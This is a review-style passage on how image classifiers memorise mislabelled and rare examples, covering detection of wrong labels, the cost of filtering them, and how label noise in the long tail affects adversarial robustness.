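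Calibration helps more with rare classes than with rare kinds of example within a class. The study's calibration methods adjust confidence class by class and largely preserve the order of examples within each class. If an owl looks more suspicious than a mislabelled bird before calibration, it probably still will afterwards. The study used only linear models, so its results may not carry over to deep networks.

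*Fisher Rank Inflation* tries more directly to rule out rarity as the explanation. The Fisher rank rises while a network memorises wrong labels and falls once it has fitted them, and the researchers measured how much each example added to the rank at its peak. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, they compared mislabelled examples that the network had already fitted with the correctly labelled examples with the highest losses. The mislabelled examples added 0.075 each on average, while the correctly labelled ones slightly reduced the rank. The researchers conclude that the measure does not simply pick out difficult or rare examples.

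However, the correctly labelled images in this comparison were the ones the network had fitted least well. A closer test would use rare, correctly labelled images that the network had already memorised. The researchers acknowledge that loss is an imperfect measure of whether an image is rare or difficult.

The measure had an AUC of only 0.61 on the human labelling errors in CIFAR-10N Worst. Almost all of the 100 highest-ranked images were mislabelled, but they made up only about 12% of the mislabelled images among the 2,048 tested. The researchers do not recommend the measure as a general detector.

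### Where networks memorise each kind

If networks stored wrong labels and rare correct labels in different places, it might be possible to delete the wrong ones and keep the rare correct ones. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) looked for where networks store memorised examples when trained with 10% of labels flipped at random.

Earlier work had suggested that memorisation happens mostly in the last few layers. To test this, the researchers reset one layer of a trained network at a time and retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still predicted nearly all of the wrong labels it had originally been trained on, so the other layers must have contained enough information to reproduce them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with atypical images and no added label noise, they could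 retrain any single layer on only the typical images and the network would still classify the atypical ones correctly.

Individual examples depended on few units. The researchers switched off the most important units for an image one at a time until the prediction changed. This took 5.1 units on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The important units for both were spread over similar layers. Using the number of units to detect mislabelled images gave an AUC of 0.89, slightly below the 0.93 for forgetting time.

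Maini and colleagues then designed a network that confines memorisation to known units. Some units are always active during training. Each training image also has a few units of its own, which are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switched off all the image-specific units:

| Dataset | Accuracy on correct training labels | Accuracy on wrong training labels | Test accuracy |
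|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

This removed almost all of the wrong labels, but on CIFAR-10 the network also lost about 9% of the correct ones (roughly 4,100 images). Most of these were unusual or ambiguous, or had been mislabelled in the original dataset. The image-specific units had therefore stored useful rare examples along with the errors, as we would expect if the network memorises both in the same way.

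Test accuracy still improved, but the rare examples may have been useful. With one label in ten wrong, the benefit of forgetting the errors could easily outweigh the harm from losing the rare images. To measure that harm, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on data with very few wrong labels.

### Does detection refute Feldman?

Detectors can often tell the horse labelled "deer" from the owl labelled "bird" using the training set alone. A training method could therefore avoid fitting some wrong labels while still fitting the rare examples. But Feldman's theory already treats these two cases differently, because the many correctly labelled horses reduce the confidence margin of the "deer" label to zero. His claim that mislabelled and rare correct examples are indistinguishable applies to examples that have no such neighbours.

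| Examples to tell apart | Evidence in the training set | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Common image with a wrong label, rare image with a correct one | Similar images contradict the wrong label | Detectors often succeed with random errors |
| Rare image with a wrong label, rare image with a correct one | Resemblance to other kinds of image | Published tests do not isolate this case |
| Rare kind that will appear again, outlier that will not | Almost none | Detectors do not attempt it |

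Randomly flipping labels is a poor test of whether a detector can tell mislabelled examples from rare correct ones, because most of the flipped labels belong to images with many correctly labelled neighbours. A rare image has few close neighbours, so the detector has to rely on the image's resemblance to other kinds of image, which can be misleading. If an owl photographed from below looks like an aeroplane, a detector may flag the correct label "bird" and accept the wrong label "aeroplane". Resemblance would help with other rare images, such as an owl whose clearly visible feathers make it look like other birds.

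None of these methods can handle the duck in a knitted hat, because how a network learns the duck's label is weak evidence of how often such ducks will appear in new data.

Feldman's assumption therefore holds less strictly for real images, although these results do not refute it. Networks can use features that his model leaves out, which sometimes makes wrong labels detectable even on unfamiliar images. To find out how often, researchers would need to flip labels only on rare images and check how often detectors could tell the mislabelled images from equally rare ones with correct labels.

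### What filtering costs

Detectors are most commonly used to remove suspicious examples before retraining. Pleiss and colleagues did this on standard datasets with their original labels, and compared their method with INCV, an earlier one that repeatedly filters the data through cross-validation.

| Dataset | Test error with all data | Area under the margin: images removed, test error | INCV: images removed, test error |
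|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 3.0%, 7.9% | 8.5%, 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.0% | 13.0%, 31.8% | 27.4%, 38.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% | 19.9%, 48.6% | 27.6%, 56.1% |
| ImageNet | 24.2% | 2.7%, 24.4% | 7.4%, 29.5% |

INCV increased the networks' test error on all four datasets, and Pleiss and colleagues suggest that it wrongly flags difficult but useful images as mislabelled. INCV also trains its networks differently, which may account for some of the increase. Pleiss and colleagues' own method did better, but its gains on these fairly clean datasets were small. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, removing the suspicious labels changed test error by only 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with Feldman's view that fitting the mislabelled examples in such benchmarks does little harm.

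The CIFAR-100 result is harder to reconcile with the idea that unusual images are valuable. Accuracy improved after the method removed 13% of the images, although Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in only about 6% of the test labels. Unless the true error rate is at least twice as high, many of the removed images had correct labels. These correctly labelled images may have been mostly ambiguous images or outliers. The method presumably kept most of the small group of influential images whose removal reduced accuracy in Feldman and Zhang's experiment.

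Methods that keep every image can have a similar drawback. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that keeps a network's predictions close to its earlier ones, so that it does not memorise wrong labels. This works for the mislabelled horse, which the network at first classifies correctly. But if the network's early prediction for the owl is "aeroplane", the penalty discourages it from learning the correct label.

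Whether filtering helps depends on where the errors are. Suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong in Feldman's Zipf example with 50,000 training examples and ten classes. A filter removes 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones, and all the correct labels it removes belong to singletons. Losing these 2,425 singletons adds about 2.1 percentage points to the test error.

If the wrong labels are on very common kinds of image, removing them lowers the test error by up to 2.7 points, so the filter is worth using. If they are all on singletons, removing them lowers it by only about 0.1 points, because the network can then only guess and is still wrong nine times out of ten. In that case, the filter would increase the test error by about 1.9 points overall. Filtering is therefore most likely to do harm if Feldman is right that labelling errors fall mainly on atypical images.

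## What noise in the long tail does to adversarial robustness

The harm from filtering and the benefit from fitting both concern test accuracy, which researchers measure on ordinary new images, whereas an attacker can choose the image. Adversarial risk is the chance that a small, deliberately chosen change to an input makes the classifier wrong, and it can be high even when test accuracy is almost perfect. Paleka and Sanyal argue that fitting wrong labels raises this risk, but much less when the mislabelled examples are in the long tail.

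### Why test accuracy can miss the damage

Sanyal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every possible image correctly except the mislabelled training photographs, to which it gives their wrong labels. Its test error is zero, because a new photograph almost never matches a training photograph exactly. But if any new photograph of a horse is close enough to a training photograph of a horse mislabelled "deer", an attacker can alter its pixels slightly until the two match, and the classifier will then answer "deer".

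Sanyal and colleagues looked for this effect in networks. In their simplest experiment, they took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, made 4,000 copies with random visual noise, and flipped some of the labels. The attacker could change each pixel by about a quarter of its range. When the copies were nearly identical, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With more visual noise, the network began to memorise the wrong labels. At one noise level, test error stayed very low while adversarial error rose rapidly.

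Most of the successful attacks moved an image close to a mislabelled training image, as the explanation predicts. Successful attacks were much rarer after 20 training steps than after 160. At 20 steps, the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones. Sanyal and colleagues again found that adversarial error rose sharply with label noise on the full MNIST dataset and CIFAR-10, while test error rose much more slowly.

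Wrong labels are only one cause of vulnerability, and removing them doesn't make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues also reduced adversarial error by training a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and adding up its outputs to predict the 20 broad groups. This suggests networks are more robust when they learn finer distinctions within a group.

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives a more extreme, theoretical version of the same split. It describes cases in which fitting noise barely raises ordinary error but makes adversarial risk extremely large, even though the true function is robust.

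### A limit that applies to every interpolating classifier

Paleka and Sanyal's Theorem 2 covers any distribution of data with two classes and uniform label noise. Choose any region *C* of the input space, and let μ(*C*) be the share of the data inside it. Let η be the noise rate and ρ the distance an attacker can move an input. Let *N* be the number of patches needed to cover *C*, where any two points in the same patch are at most ρ apart. Suppose the number of training examples is at least

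*m* = (8*N* / (μ(*C*)η)) × log(2*N*/δ).

Under these conditions, Paleka and Sanyal state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial risk of at least μ(*C*)/4.

The proof counts how much of the data lies near a wrong label:

1. Divide *C* into *N* patches that do not overlap, and ignore any patch holding less than μ(*C*)/(2*N*) of the data. The ignored patches hold at most half of the data in *C*.
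2. In each remaining patch, take the inputs from the more common true class. These make up at least half of what is left, or μ(*C*)/4 in total.
3. With *m* training examples, every remaining patch very probably contains a mislabelled example from its more common class.
4. An interpolating classifier gives that example its wrong label. An attacker can move any of the inputs counted in step 2 onto the example in its patch, so all of them are vulnerable.

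The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the limit applies to any architecture or training method that fits every label. The difficulty is that the argument requires so much data. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if an attacker can change each by a tenth of its range, covering every possible image takes about 10⁷⁸⁴ patches, while MNIST has only 60,000 training images.

Real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, so fewer patches are needed to cover them. But for 50,000 training images with 9% of labels wrong, and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies to the whole dataset only if about 70 patches cover it. Every photograph in a patch would have to be close enough to every other for the attacker to change one into the other, and CIFAR-10's images are very unlikely to fall into 70 groups of near-copies. Researchers could instead apply the theorem to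 a small, dense region, but it would then guarantee vulnerability for only a small share of the data.

The result is nearly tight without further assumptions about the learning algorithm, so a sharper proof would not strengthen it much. For example, the classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled photographs interpolates the training data, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost no new image lies close enough to a mislabelled one for a small change to cause an error.

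Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, found a similar pattern when the output is a number instead of a class. They proved that even the best interpolating method has extra error under attack, because the attacker can move an input to the noisiest training point within reach. For *n* training points in *d* dimensions, this extra error stops shrinking once the attacker's reach is about *n*^(−1/*d*). More data can therefore make an interpolating method less robust by putting more noisy points within reach.

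In one of Peng and Yang's simulations, with 80 training points, a smooth curve had a loss of 0.072 with no attack and 0.158 when the attacker could move the input by 0.05. They then forced the same curve to pass within 0.3 of every noisy training output. The loss with no attack was still 0.072, but the loss under attack rose to 0.489.

They conclude that interpolating networks cannot achieve the best possible robustness. For images, though, the threshold is very high. Ignoring constants, it is *n*^(−1/*d*), which for 60,000 points in 784 dimensions is about 0.99, nearly the full range of a pixel. Their theory also assumes that the data are spread fairly evenly over the input space. This leaves out a long tail, so the theory cannot show whether errors there do less harm.

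Neither theorem therefore explains why Sanyal and colleagues found that ordinary amounts of label noise made networks much more vulnerable on real datasets. Networks presumably do not fit a wrong label only at a single point. Paleka and Sanyal suggest, from experiments on artificial data, that how networks learn greatly reduces the amount of data needed for the effect. Their poster adds that fitting noise makes networks vulnerable to changes that move an image away from what real photographs look like.

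### Common groups and rare groups

Uniform noise mislabels examples at the same rate everywhere, so many of the mislabelled examples lie in dense regions and have many neighbours. Proposition 6 of Paleka and Sanyal compares this with noise confined to the tail, for data drawn half from *A* common subpopulations and half from *B* rare ones, where *B* is much larger than *A*.

An example with 10 common groups and 10,000 rare ones shows the size of the difference. Each common group has 5% of the data, and each rare group has 0.005%. Every group occupies its own interval of length 0.5 on a line, and its members are spread evenly across the interval and share one true label. There are 2,000 training examples, 5% of them mislabelled. An attacker can move an input by 0.1 in either direction, which is not enough to cross the gaps between groups.

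With uniform noise, each common group contains about 100 training examples, about five of them mislabelled. From a point well inside the group, the attacker can reach a stretch of length 0.2, which contains two wrong labels on average. The chance that it contains none is e⁻², or about 14%. Near the ends, the attacker can reach less of the group, so this chance rises to about 23% on average. Overall, about 83% of the group is vulnerable. Since the common groups hold half of the data, they alone contribute about 41 percentage points of adversarial risk, whichever interpolating classifier we choose.

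If all 100 wrong labels are instead in rare groups, each could make its whole group vulnerable, but 100 groups out of 10,000 contain only 0.5% of the data.

| Where the 100 wrong labels fall | Vulnerable data in common groups | Vulnerable data in rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all examples | About 41% for any interpolating classifier | At most 0.25% for the best one |
| Rare groups only | None for the best interpolating classifier | At most 0.5% for the best one |

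Errors in the tail could leave 41% of the data vulnerable without affecting other groups only if more than 8,000 rare groups had a wrong label, which is four times the number of examples in the training set.

(The direct calculation is much stronger than Theorem 2 here. Covering the ten common groups takes 50 patches, so with δ = 0.05 the theorem needs about 122,000 examples, and it then guarantees an adversarial risk of only 12.5%.)

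Paleka and Sanyal also prove that uniform noise is nearly as harmful as deliberate poisoning, in which an adversary chooses which labels to change. In the same example, a poisoner needs three well-placed wrong labels to make a whole common group vulnerable, so 30 are enough for all ten groups. Random errors are less efficient because some land close together, but 300 of them would leave more than 99% of the common data vulnerable. Random errors are nearly as harmful because a poisoner can do serious damage only in dense regions, where random errors also land.

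### What the proposition leaves open

The result for uniform noise is stronger than the one for tail noise because it holds for every classifier that fits the training labels. The result for tail noise shows only that a classifier with low adversarial risk exists, and training may not find it.

In the worked example, no algorithm could find the proposition's classifier without outside knowledge. About 1,000 training examples come from the 10,000 rare groups, so roughly 9,000 groups do not appear in the training set at all. The classifier labels them correctly anyway. A real algorithm would have to guess, and with two equally likely classes it would get about 23% of all new inputs wrong, with or without an attacker. Those mistakes come from missing data, not wrong labels, so the comparison between the two kinds of noise can still hold. But a trained network's adversarial risk would be much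 higher than 0.5%.

A more serious problem is the assumption that each wrong label affects only its own rare group. If ten of the 100 wrong labels each also changed predictions in the middle of a different common group, up to 20% of the data could become vulnerable. The wide gaps on the line prevent this for the best classifier. Photographs are not guaranteed to have such gaps, and a picture of an owl from below may lie close to many ordinary pictures of aeroplanes.

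This matters because Paleka and Sanyal can explain why label noise does so much damage on datasets far smaller than Theorem 2 requires only if networks spread the effect of a wrong label. If networks do that for wrong labels on common images, they may do it for rare ones too. The argument from the tail works only if the effect mostly stays among similar images. Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment with mislabelled cats suggests that it does for ordinary test images, but they did not test images altered by an attacker.

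### Human errors and uniform errors

Paleka and Sanyal tested the effect of realistic label errors by training ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the networks fit every training label. They used three versions of each dataset's labels: the original labels, the human labels from CIFAR-10N or CIFAR-100N, and the original labels with uniform noise at the human error rate (about 9% for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100). They then measured adversarial error for attacks of several sizes.

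Networks that had fitted human errors were less vulnerable than networks that had fitted uniform noise. The paper plots the results as curves without listing the values, so the size of the gap is hard to give. On the poster, Paleka and Sanyal attribute the gap to human errors falling in the long tail. Their evidence is the comparison of memorisation scores, which cannot distinguish rare images from ambiguous ones.

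The result applies only to attacks, and human errors are not milder in general. In tests by Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-10, human errors reduced ordinary test accuracy much more than matched synthetic errors did. Adversarial error is the same as test error when the attacker cannot change the image, so human errors may well do more harm than uniform noise when attacks are absent or very weak, and less as attacks get stronger.

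Errors on isolated rare images could produce this pattern. A network that fits such an error may misclassify the whole rare group, which reduces test accuracy, but few other images are close enough to be at risk. At least two other explanations do not involve rarity.

People tend to confuse classes that look alike, as Wei and colleagues describe, whereas uniform noise is as likely to label a cat "truck" as "dog". A cat that people mistake for a dog is probably already close to the boundary between the two classes, where images are vulnerable even if every label is right. In the interval example, suppose two groups from different classes touch. Every input within 0.1 of the border is vulnerable even with correct labels. A wrong label 0.02 from the border makes only another 4% of its group vulnerable, whereas one in the middle of the group can add 40%. Human errors could therefore do fairly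 little harm to robustness even if they all fell on common images.

Human errors may also cluster, as with the moose labelled "horse". If the five wrong labels in each common group were all in one spot, they would leave at most 40% of the group vulnerable, compared with 83% when scattered. Clustered errors also reduce test accuracy more than scattered ones, which fits the results from Wei and colleagues.

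Errors in the tail are less plausible as the only explanation for CIFAR-100, because with 40% of the labels wrong, many errors must be on common images. Any gap there must come from a partial concentration of errors in the tail or from one of the other causes.

A better test could use Wei and colleagues' existing matched synthetic labels, which mix up the same classes as the human labels but on random images. Researchers could train networks on these labels and then attack the networks. If adversarial error turned out the same as for human errors, the choice of classes would explain the gap. If human errors still did less damage, it would matter which images people mislabel. Researchers could then test which kind of placement is responsible by training more networks with the same number of errors placed on rare images, on images near a class boundary or in clusters.

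### When robust training skips the tail

Adversarial training, the standard defence, alters each training image to make the network misclassify it, then trains the network to give the right label. In principle this discourages the network from fitting a wrong label among correctly labelled neighbours, because it would have to give two different answers within the range of changes an attacker can make.

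Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with random labels on 15% of the images. Ordinary training fitted every label, while adversarial training missed 997, of which 994 were among the randomised labels. Randomising 15% of 60,000 labels makes about 8,100 of them wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven-eighths of the errors. Their description of robust training as ignoring label noise is therefore too strong.

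It also skipped some images that were worth memorising. On CIFAR-10, stronger adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy on both training and test images:

| Size of the attack used in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Small (0.25) | 97.2% | 92.8% |
| Larger (1.0) | 86.0% | 81.6% |

The training images that only the adversarially trained network got wrong had higher memorisation scores than other images in their classes. The test images it got wrong tended to depend heavily on a particular training image. Sanyal and colleagues also found pairs by eye in which the network failed on both an unusual training image and a very similar test image. These results further support Feldman's claim that memorising rare examples improves accuracy, and they come from a method not designed to suppress memorisation. However, adversarial training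 changes much else about a network, so the lost accuracy cannot all be due to the tail.

Recent work suggests a trade-off between robustness and the benefits of memorisation, even when labels are correct. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), adding more hard examples to adversarial training raised ordinary test accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack. The proposed explanation is that the network memorises details specific to each hard training image, which protect that image against attack but don't help with new hard images.

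Li and colleagues describe work that separates atypical examples into benign and harmful. Memorising the benign ones improved accuracy on unaltered images and had little effect on robustness. The researchers therefore designed a form of adversarial training that favours benign examples and reduces the influence of harmful ones. "Hard" examples probably include both kinds, as well as ambiguous or mislabelled ones, which may be why adding them lowers robustness.

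*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) comes closest to testing whether it matters which images are mislabelled. The researchers identified training images that a network could not learn to classify robustly in a way that generalised to new images, and gave them random labels. Adversarial training still fitted nearly all of these labels, and accuracy on attacked test images followed the same course as with the original labels, including the decline late in training. Randomising the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely reduced performance on new data.

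Wrong labels therefore did far less damage on the first group, much as Paleka and Sanyal would predict if those images were rare. But the researchers chose the images by how hard they were to learn, not by how many similar images the dataset contained. They also trained the networks adversarially, whereas Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is about networks that simply fit the labels they are given.
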